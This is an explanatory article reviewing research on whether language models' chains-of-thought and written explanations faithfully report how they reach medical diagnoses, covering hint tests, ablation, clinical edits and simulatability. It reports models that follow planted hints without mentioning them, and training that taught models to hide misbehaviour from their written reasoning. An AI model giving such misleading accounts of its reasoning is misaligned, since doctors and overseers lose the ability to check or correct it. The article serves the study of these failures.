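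The hidden chain may be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer, and summarising it may introduce further errors. If the chain contains "the family doctor suspects a clot, so start there", the summarising model could drop that sentence as unimportant. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but users cannot check this because they receive the original only in encrypted form. They also cannot reliably get around the summary by asking Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, because several recent models may refuse.

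OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for a developer's question about the capital of France. The summary describes the question as straightforward and mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's charm. The answer is a single plain sentence, and the summary does not explain how the model arrived at Paris.

### Commentary on another model's prediction

Some systems use a language model to put another model's prediction into words. For example, an X-ray classifier returns "pneumonia, 87%", and a language model turns this result into a paragraph for the doctor. The language model can use only the information about the classifier that the developer passes to it. If it receives just the image and the label, it has no information about how the classifier worked, and it will describe what usually accompanies pneumonia on an X-ray. The false paragraph about the woman's lower lobe could easily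 arise this way.

A developer could also give the language model the classifier's heat map or feature scores. How accurately the written explanation describes the classifier then depends on how faithful those are, and the language model can add its own errors. For example, if finding A has a Shapley score of 20, the language model might write that A alone raises the risk by 20 points, when half of that came from A's interaction with finding B.

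### What training rewards

Training doesn't ensure that a model's explanation matches the computation behind its answer, because the usual stages never compare the two. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, in which the explanations come from doctors and textbooks. The model learns from this how people justify diagnoses, but nothing about its own calculations. Later training on worked examples has the same limitation, since people or other models wrote the examples.

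Developers then train the model on feedback from people. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, describes the usual procedure. People rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a small network learns to predict their preferences as a single score. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score higher. The rankers see only text, so they can reward plausibility but not faithfulness.

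Developers of reasoning models also reward right answers. This ties the chain to the answer to some extent, because it favours steps that help the model get the answer right. But a chain that leaves out the deciding factor gets the same reward if the answer is right. Suppose the man really has a clot, the letter decided the model's answer, and the model produces two chains. In the first it writes "the family doctor suspects a clot and nothing here rules it out", and in the second it goes through his heart rate, his pain and his recent long flight. Both chains end in the right answer, but people will probably prefer the second, and training will then push the model towards the less faithful chain.

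Rewarding models for good-looking reasoning can make their written reasoning less reliable. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which developers penalised models for writing reasoning that revealed misbehaviour. The models still misbehaved, but learned to write reasoning that didn't reveal it. Training can also help, though only partly. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, mentioned hints planted in its prompts 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

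### Four conditions and three ways to fail

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain-of-thought alone does not explain a model's output, and they set four conditions for a faithful one, including causal relevance and causal dependence. Causal relevance means that each step affects the answer. A step fails this condition if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer the same. Causal dependence means that the answer depends on the reasoning and not on something outside the chain. In their example, a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the source, in which case the geometry in the earlier steps is not the reason for the answer.

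To be complete, the chain of reasoning must include every factor that was critical to the answer, but it need not include every internal calculation. To be sound, the reasoning must meet the proper standards for the task, such as valid logic.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues concede that a faithful chain of reasoning need not be sound, since a model can reason badly, yet they call all four conditions jointly necessary. A true record of bad reasoning would be one of the most useful explanations a doctor could get, for the same reason that the heat map on the scanner marker was useful. Soundness seems to be a better standard for the model than for its explanation.

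Barez and colleagues sort the failures in published experiments into three types. One is rationalising a biased answer. In the invented case of the man with the letter, the model bases its diagnosis on the letter, but its chain of thought presents his symptoms as the reason. Barez and colleagues regard such chains as actively misleading, because the process they describe did not produce the answer.

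In another type of unfaithfulness, the model corrects an error in its written reasoning without saying so. In an invented example, a child weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram. The model writes "20 × 15 = 200" in its chain of thought, then recommends 300 mg. That dose is correct, so something other than the written arithmetic must have produced it. Unlike most unfaithfulness, a doctor can catch this by reading. The text doesn't show her which number is right, but she can calculate the dose herself.

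The remaining type is an unstated shortcut. In another invented example, a woman has attacks of headache, sweating and palpitations. The model's training text often paired these symptoms with a rare tumour of the adrenal gland, and that association alone produces the answer. The chain, however, rules out panic attacks, low blood sugar and an overactive thyroid. Every sentence in it may be true, but ruling out those conditions did not affect the answer, so the model would probably give the same one for a patient whose thyroid was overactive.

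Barez and colleagues believe that only access to the model's internals can reveal such a shortcut, and they describe these chains as "lossy, not false". This seems too lenient for one of their own examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised approximate sums, but then described the school method of carrying digits, which is a false account as well as an incomplete one. The model produced that description after its answer, however, so it is weak evidence about chains written before an answer.

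### How often researchers rely on these chains

Barez and colleagues studied how often researchers treat a chain-of-thought as a true account of a model's reasoning. They collected 1,000 papers about the technique, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, and used the language model GPT-4o to sort excerpts from each paper into five levels. The top two levels were for papers with a method or safety argument that would fail if the chains were unfaithful, such as a paper that diagnosed a model's mistakes by reading its chain. GPT-4o put 21.7% of all the papers in these levels, and 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%).

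The overall figure is probably too high. A human classified 100 randomly chosen papers and gave a lower level to 10 that GPT-4o had placed in the top two. A random 100 should contain about 22 papers that GPT-4o placed there, so a human reader might reject nearly half of them, although GPT-4o may have missed others. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought in their methods without claiming that the chains revealed anything. Barez and colleagues did extra manual checks on the medical papers, so that count may be more reliable, but 35 papers is a small number. The survey covers research papers, so practices in hospitals could be better or worse.

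Confusion between a model's written explanation and the logic behind its conclusion is easy to find in medical writing. *Critique of impure reason* defines "reasoning behaviour" as the flow of logic in a system that leads to a conclusion, and treats it as equivalent to explainable AI. Knowing that logic would explain the conclusion, but the doctor has only the model's text, which may not match it.

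### Whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful

Much of the evidence that chains-of-thought are unfaithful comes from experiments with hints. Researchers add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to a question. If the model's answer changes to A and the chain doesn't mention the professor, they count the chain as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that such a chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

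Both groups of researchers agree that a chain of thought has to leave something out, because a language model computes many things in parallel and the chain is a single line of text. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain, presumably because it had other ways to reach the answer. The two groups disagree partly about what "faithfulness" means, since Barez and colleagues include completeness and Zaman and Srivastava don't. But Barez and colleagues require only that a chain include the critical factors, and it is hard to argue that a hint that changes the answer isn't one.

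Zaman and Srivastava also took reasoning chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains, and in one setting with a larger model it changed for 72%. Those chains had therefore contributed to the answer, though they weren't necessarily true. Some answers may also have changed just because three dots are unusual input for a model, as can happen when black squares are placed on a breast scan.

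The researchers then ran the same questions many times, because a model that leaves out the hint only to be brief should eventually mention it. With the professor hint, one small model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the prompt's formatting. If the chance of a mention were the same for every question, 13% per attempt would be enough to reach about 90% over 16 attempts. A doctor, however, reads only one chain of thought and has no list of hints to look for.

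Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains that the model writes in response to each, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then, averaged over many questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

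Researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the reasoning chain the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out and inserting the chain the model wrote with the hint.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "pulmonary embolism" a 20% probability when the letter's last line is missing. Adding the line but keeping the old chain raises the probability to 45%, a direct effect of 25 points. Leaving the line out and using the chain about the man's heart rate and pain instead raises it from 20% to 50%, an indirect effect of 30 points. Much of the letter's influence therefore passes through a chain that never mentions the letter. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three of their small models, often similar in size to the direct one.

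This is good evidence that chains can contribute to the answer even when they omit the hint. The doctor should still worry, because if the letter influenced which findings the chain mentions, she is reading findings selected to fit the family doctor's guess, and nothing in the chain shows that there was a guess. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not prove the rest of the chain false, but for a reader who needs to know what decided the answer, the omission can do as much harm as a false statement.

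Their results are also limited because they tested mostly small models on general-knowledge questions, and because the model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint found only 31% of real mentions. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the main comparisons using only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

### Problems that need written steps

Another defence of chains-of-thought is that models need them to solve some hard problems. A model computes each token in a fixed number of stages. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than this, the model can solve it only by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, as people do with long division. The answer must then depend partly on the written steps. Barez and colleagues accept that this may happen in complex tasks and recommend judging faithfulness task by task.

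In medicine the argument probably applies best to calculations, such as adjusting a drug dose for weight, then for kidney function, then for dialysis, and less well to recognising shingles from a description, which a model can probably do without any written steps. Even on hard problems, a model may not use its written steps in the way they suggest. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which strings of meaningless dots improved models' results on some tasks, and others in which models trained on corrupted steps did about as well as those trained on correct ones. Still, when an ordinary model writes out a dose calculation in plain English, the simplest account is that it uses the numbers it wrote.

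A model can need its written steps to reach an answer even when those steps leave out part of the reason for it. For example, the steps might include all the arithmetic for an antibiotic dose but omit that the model chose the drug because a letter in its input had suggested it.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a model needed written steps to solve a problem. The obvious test is to make the model answer without them and see whether it fails. But Anthropic's guide lists several models on which developers cannot turn reasoning off, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects the setting that would turn it off. Testers can only ask these models for less reasoning. Even if the hidden steps did produce the answer, the doctor sees at most a summary of them.

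### Whether people's reasons are any better

People also misreport why they chose something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Language models have shown similar behaviour on multiple-choice questions, favouring whichever answer letter had been correct in the examples and then generating explanations that justified the choice by its content. A doctor who had read the family doctor's letter might likewise cite the man's pain and sincerely believe that the letter had made no difference.

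Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to demand faithfulness from a model, partly because investigators can test a person's account against documents and other evidence, while people often accept a chain-of-thought without any such test. They add that training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of its text, something people are not normally taught as they grow up.

Comparing models with doctors shows mainly how little medicine relies on doctors' own accounts of their thinking. Doctors pass examinations and work under supervision for years, colleagues give second opinions, and hospitals review deaths. Well-written operation notes do not excuse a surgeon's poor results. If doctors' reasons are unreliable in the same way as a model's, that is a reason to check models by other means too. Some of those checks are easier with a model, because a hospital can delete the last line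 of a letter and run the case again, which is impossible with a doctor who has already read it.

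## Testing a written explanation by changing the case

Running the man's case again without the last line of the letter would show whether that line had affected the diagnosis, regardless of what the model wrote about his pain and heart rate. Researchers have based several tests of written explanations on this idea. The tests require only the model's input and output, so outsiders can run them even on a commercial model whose developer hides the model's reasoning.

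### Removing, adding and altering

Ablation means removing a piece of the input or the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. In the usual medical version, the model answers a case and names the findings it relied on. The tester then deletes one of those findings and asks again. A changed answer suggests that the finding mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the finding, but it may still have used it the first time.

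A hint test adds a cue instead, usually one with no medical content. If the answer then changes, the tester has a good idea why, because she added the cue. The test can show that an explanation left out the cue's influence, but only for the kinds of cue that testers think to add.

A clinical edit replaces one fact with another, for example "acute" with "chronic". The tester checks whether the answer changes and whether the new fact appears in the reasoning. To interpret the result, she needs a clinician to judge whether the answer should have changed.

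### Planted hints

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) established the design of hint tests by adding biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, or worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the chains-of-thought didn't mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains-of-thought mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers could not treat length as a sign of completeness.

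Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 general-knowledge and science questions. The hints moved 10,276 answers to the option they named. The rate at which the chain acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, while Barez and colleagues cite 59% for the same model. Young suggests that the gap with Chen and colleagues came from blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

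The method of counting acknowledgements can make as large a difference. For the hint about a Stanford professor, a procedure that mainly searched for key phrases found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of the affected chains. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found one in 53.9% of the same chains. A chain that names the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds would count as an acknowledgement under the first method but not the second. A model's acknowledgement rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the wording of the hint and the rule for counting.

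The models in Young's study were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. They did so in 35.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% for a hint from a stolen answer key. *MedOmni-45°*, by Ji, Guo and colleagues, reports a similar weakness in seven models tested on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint. On average, fewer than 10% of the chains of thought acknowledged a hint about the model's own earlier response, and hints embedded in structured data were acknowledged just as rarely. GPT-4o acknowledged hints in roughly 20% to 30% of cases, and the open-weight model QwQ-32B in up to 84%. The earlier-response hint seldom changed an answer, but it is the most realistic of the seven because a patient's record may already contain the software's previous output. A second diagnosis could then rest on the first without any sign of this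 in the text.

Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions from MedQA, which is modelled on the American medical licensing exam. They added a line naming one option as correct. When the line named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%.

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in 51 of Claude's 100 explanations and in none of the other two models' explanations. The search could have missed subtle mentions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the models. Claude chose the wrong option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. Of its 80 answers that matched the wrong hint, 41 came with a mention that a reader could have noticed, and 39 did not.

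As Afolabi and colleagues concede, it is unsurprising that a model trained to follow instructions accepts a flat statement that an answer is correct. A junior doctor might do the same with a consultant's note. But a doctor who reads the model's explanation as a second opinion needs to know that it repeats the answer the model was given.

The team also tried one of Turpin's cues, giving the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always B. The models wrongly picked B in at most 2% of cases. Newer models may be less sensitive to such patterns, or the questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter. Either way, the pattern had almost no effect on the answers, so the lack of any mention of it in the explanations is not evidence that they were unfaithful.

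Readers who see only the final answer will probably find even fewer acknowledgements of the hint. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers written for the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including any mention of the hint. In either case, a doctor who saw only the answer would not learn about the hint.

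### A newborn and five cited concepts

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used ablation on 150 MedQA questions. One case describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what further evaluation would most likely show, GPT-4o-mini chose a low parathyroid hormone level, which would fit DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the face, heart and parathyroid glands.

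The model cited five concepts, and the team removed them one at a time:

| Concept removed | Answer afterwards | Counted as causal |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual facial features | Unchanged | No |
| Heart anomaly | Changed | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the explanation scored 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the other two concepts after-the-fact rationalisations.

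The score makes the example look clearer than it is. The case as printed mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor low parathyroid function. The model inferred both, so it is unclear what the team deleted when it removed them. If only the three facts about the baby and her mother count, the score is 1/3. The team also rephrased the question three times without removing any clinical details, and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer once, to a different chromosome disorder. A change after a deletion could therefore be due to the altered wording.

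Across six models, 23.3% of the cited concepts passed the test. Scores ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 0.33 for a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Explanations of correct answers averaged 0.212, and explanations of wrong answers averaged 0.398. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

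They also warn against taking agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. The warning is sensible, though the 8.8% figure probably overstates the disagreement. The overlap was just as low, between 3% and 13%, when the same model answered the same question repeatedly, which suggests that the method counts "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defect" as different concepts.

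Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on the three commercial models they studied, using a method adapted from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and copied the words from the question that supported each one. The team replaced those words with a marker and asked the question again. The answer changed for 10% to 12% of the steps.

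The paper's own figures contradict its claim that removing steps "more often helped rather than harmed accuracy", which it treats as further evidence of rationalisation. Removing a step from one of ChatGPT's correct answers made it wrong 5% of the time, and removing a step from one of its wrong answers made it right 31% of the time. But ChatGPT had 92 correct answers and only 8 wrong ones, so the removals lost about 4.6 correct answers (5% of 92) and gained about 2.5 (31% of 8). Accuracy fell from 92% to 90%, and it also fell for the other two models.

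### When findings can replace each other

A model can get a low ablation score even if it used the findings it cited. Doctors diagnose acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, when a patient has at least two of three findings: typical abdominal pain, a high blood level of the enzyme lipase, and typical changes on a scan. Suppose a model follows exactly this rule and the patient has all three findings. The model answers "pancreatitis" and faithfully explains its answer by citing all three.

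The tester deletes the pain from the case. The answer stays the same because the lipase and the scan remain. It also stays the same if she deletes only the lipase or only the scan, so the explanation scores 0 out of 3. If she deletes any two of the findings together, the system no longer gives the diagnosis.

A second patient has the pain and the high lipase but a normal scan. The model cites the pain and the lipase. Removing either one changes the answer, so the explanation scores 2 out of 2. The model uses the same rule for both patients and explains its answers equally accurately. The scores differ only because the first patient has more evidence than the rule requires.

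Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, object that removing one step at a time, as Afolabi and colleagues did, cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that the remaining text makes redundant. In the example that Afolabi and colleagues print, a baby boy has silver hair, light skin and "recurrent bacterial infections", and they replaced those last three words with the marker. The next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. The model lost almost no information, so an unchanged answer would be very weak evidence that the step was unnecessary.

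Testing groups of findings would help. Shapley's rule gives each of the first patient's three findings a third of the credit. Five findings form 32 groups, including the empty one, so testing them all takes 32 runs per case instead of six. This is practical for a study of 150 questions, but probably not for a doctor waiting for an answer.

Redundancy may also explain why correct answers scored lower than wrong ones in the study by Bolla and colleagues. Easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer, and models usually get them right. Scores did rise with difficulty. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, although the hard group had only 23 questions.

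Another possible reason is that a model close to guessing will change its answer after almost any disturbance. Bolla and colleagues asked each unedited question ten times. Models that answered a question more consistently tended to have lower ablation scores on it, with a correlation of −0.466. The team attributes this to a stable shortcut, but a stable answer is by definition hard to change. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six models, repeated its usual answer only about 73% of the time. If its answers were equally erratic in the ablation runs, its score of 0.28 could be mostly noise. A fairer score would subtract the changes that occur without any edit.

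An experiment with controlled clues supports the redundancy explanation. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed sentences from models' written reasoning instead of from the case. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time on invented tasks with a single clue, and 35% of the time on tasks with conflicting clues, such as a film review that praises the story and condemns the acting. The figure rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. When clues conflict, one can't replace another, so each matters more. These were not medical cases, but a patient whose symptoms and blood tests conflict is more like that review than a typical exam question is.

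### From acute to chronic

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical facts in questions from four medical collections. One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The team then changed "acute" to "chronic", which turns a reaction to a recent climb into a disease of people who live at altitude. In its new chain of thought, the model still discussed acute mountain sickness, and it again chose acetazolamide.

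The study covers 14 models, but its main result comes from the 11 whose reasoning the researchers could read. The researchers edited patients' age or sex, the severity of a condition, or whether a symptom was present, making 10,615 edits in total. They then sorted the results by whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether its answer changed.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
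|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the edit** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Reasoning does not mention the edit** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In 72.9% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit. This figure comes from a keyword rule that often counted a mention where there was none. When a language model judged the reasoning by meaning instead, the share was 74.3%, so the result does not depend much on the counting method.

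It is less clear what this result means. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions. For 98.5% of them, both judged the original answer still defensible or the case ambiguous, and they never agreed that an edit had clearly made the original answer wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore accept that an unchanged answer is not a fault in itself. Their main criticism is that the chain of thought doesn't mention the edit.

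But an explanation can also be right to leave out the changed detail. If changing a patient's age from 40 to 75 makes no difference to the choice of antibiotic, a faithful explanation need not mention age. The mountain sickness chain is faulty because it names the wrong disease, and the 72.9% figure does not separate chains like it from those that only omit an irrelevant detail.

The right-hand column of the table is stronger evidence. The edit changed the answer in 19.5% of cases, and the chain mentioned the new fact in only about 15% of those cases (2.9% of all cases). These cases resemble a hint test in which the hint is a real clinical fact. A doctor comparing two such patients would see different answers, usually with no mention of the fact that changed the answer. The two clinicians rated 75 of the changed answers for harm, and both considered 10 of them harmful.

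Edits that should change the answer make a clearer test. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, a set of 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The cases in each pair differ in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis, so a model that gives the same diagnosis for both must be wrong about at least one.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies a similar approach to matching patients with clinical trials. A language model wrote edits intended to reverse the matching decision, and a second step rejected those that looked invalid. GPT-4.1 changed its decision on 563 of the 866 remaining edits (65.0%), and GPT-5 on 358 of 602 (59.5%). A small audit by clinicians raised the estimates to about 73% and 67%. These rates are far above the 10% to 12% in the ablation test, and the main reason is probably that the edits targeted facts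 that should decide the match. About a third of the decisions still did not change after an edit that should have changed them.

### Whether exam questions need the reasoning at all

Xu and colleagues also altered the models' written reasoning. They cut chains short, deleted steps, changed numbers and swapped the order, then let the model continue from the altered text. This tests causal relevance (whether the written reasoning affects the answer), one of the conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful chain. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. But the models still had the question, so they may have solved it again from the beginning.

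Nine of the models did about as well when the team asked them to answer without written reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 points in favour of answering directly. Most of these exam questions evidently don't require written reasoning, probably because they call for recognition more than calculation.

Some models' training data may also have included the questions, since all four collections are public. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from about 77% to 39%. A model that had worked out the answer should have found it under its new letter. A drop this large is worth replicating before anyone relies on it, but it suggests that exam performance can depend on something other than medical knowledge.

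Basu and Chakraborty report the same pattern in newer models. Removing one step from the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6-R changed fewer than 2% of its answers on 486 MedQA questions. The same test changed 24% of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on MedQA, but between 74% and 88% on five other tasks. They call reasoning "decorative" when its steps make no difference and it does not improve accuracy. Their medical results need some caution, because they put Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MedQA at 42%, while Afolabi and colleagues measured 89%. They attribute the low score to real mistakes by the model, but a problem with their set-up seems at least as likely.

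"Decorative" is also a milder criticism than it sounds. Xu and colleagues use it for a chain that does not drive the final answer, and they distinguish this from an unfaithful chain, which misdescribes what drove the answer. A decorative chain is not evidence of how the model reached its answer, but it can still contain true statements about the patient that help a doctor check that answer.

### Measuring every influence at once

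In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) avoid several of these problems by comparing how strongly each concept in a question influences the answer with how often the explanations cite it. They introduce the method with an example about two applicants for a nursing job, a man and a woman. Across 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, personality and skills, but never gender.

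To measure influence, a second language model rewrites the question so that one concept takes a different value and the rest stays the same. The effect of concept $C$ in question $x$ is

$$\text{effect}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C \to v})\ \|\ P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

where $V$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{C \to v}$ is the question with the concept changed to $v$, and $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and the rates at which the explanations cite the concepts. A score of 1 means that the model cites concepts in proportion to their influence.

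In the case of the man with the letter, suppose that the family doctor's suspicion has an effect of 0.8 and the explanations never cite it. The man's recent flight has an effect of 0.2 and is cited in 60% of the explanations, while his pain has an effect of 0.1 and is cited in 90%. With these invented numbers, the correlation between a factor's effect and how often it is cited is −0.98. The larger a factor's effect, the less often the explanations cite it. Listing the figures for each factor also shows where the explanations go wrong, which a score of 3/5 alone would not.

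Because the method works with probabilities, it can detect the effect of a finding that lowers the chance of an answer from 90% to 60%, even if the model's usual choice stays the same. It also samples several responses to each question, so one erratic run matters less. But it changes only one concept at a time, so it would miss the influence of all three findings in the first pancreatitis patient. On medical questions, Matton and colleagues found cases in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave misleading explanations of which evidence had influenced their answers.

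### Changing the X-ray

For models that interpret images, the tester can change either the image or the accompanying text. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both kinds on six models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. Commercial models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4% on whether the explanation acknowledged what had influenced the answer, even though some open-source models were as accurate as the commercial ones. An automatic evaluator did the scoring and agreed well with four radiologists on this measure. Even when an explanation mentioned a planted cue, the rest of it was not necessarily based on the image.

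The most drastic way to change the case is to remove the X-ray altogether. For *CheXthought* (2026), researchers asked several models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step but supplied no image. Every model described abnormal findings every time. An explanation that cites findings from a nonexistent image can't be faithful, but a reader who assumed there was an X-ray couldn't tell from the text that it was missing.

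A correct answer does not show that the model used the image either. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes tests in which researchers swapped in another patient's X-ray, covered the relevant region or removed the image. A medical model given only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also received the image. A hospital can easily run the swap test itself. If the model writes the same explanation for a different patient's X-ray, the explanation was not based on the X-ray.

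### What doctors and lay readers noticed

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay readers to rate the three commercial models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT's replies highest for accuracy, at 4.03 out of 5, followed by Claude's at 3.65 and Gemini's at 3.49. The lay readers trusted all three about equally, with average ratings between 3.83 and 3.98. They found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand and ChatGPT's the hardest, the reverse of the physicians' order for accuracy.

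The numbers are rough because there were so few raters and they agreed only moderately. The physicians scored qualities they could judge from the text, such as logic, completeness and potential harm. The paper presents these ratings as a judgement of faithfulness, but the physicians had no way to see whether a reply correctly described how the model had produced it. The hint test had already shown that two of these models could follow a wrong hint in most cases without mentioning it.

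### How old the tested models are

Most of these results come from small or superseded models. Bolla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and several open-weight models, including a medical model with eight billion parameters. Xu and colleagues read the chains of 11 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and also used three commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ji and colleagues and Matton and colleagues used commercial models from 2025 or earlier. The three that Afolabi and colleagues tested were current at the time but no longer are. Basu and Chakraborty used the most recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6-R.

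Newer models may do better or worse. In Young's results, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than the older QwQ-32B, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A hospital could run the same tests on either model, but it could look for an acknowledgement only in the answer or in a summary of the reasoning.

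## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's other answers

Ablation and hint tests examine one finding or one planted cue at a time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) take a broader approach in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that if an explanation correctly reports what a model bases its answers on, someone who has read it should be better at guessing the model's answer for a slightly different patient. Researchers call this property simulatability, because the reader simulates the model.

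They illustrate the idea with a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, yet the model gives different answers, so age presumably made the difference. Suppose the model clears the first patient, a man in his forties, but not the second, a man in his sixties. If the model explains that it cleared the younger man because his heart tracing and cholesterol were normal, a reader will wrongly expect it to clear the older man, whose results are also normal. If the explanation adds that the same chest pain would be more worrying at sixty, the reader will probably predict the second answer correctly. A doctor could also dispute that explanation if she thought the model gave age too much weight.

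### How the test works

Mayne and colleagues give the model under test, which they call the reference model, a short description of a patient. It answers yes or no and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a second patient from the same dataset whose record differs in one or two entries. A predictor, also a language model, receives both descriptions and the first answer, and predicts how the reference model will answer for the second patient. It makes another prediction after receiving the explanation as well. Finally, the reference model answers for the second patient, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

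They summarise the result as the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

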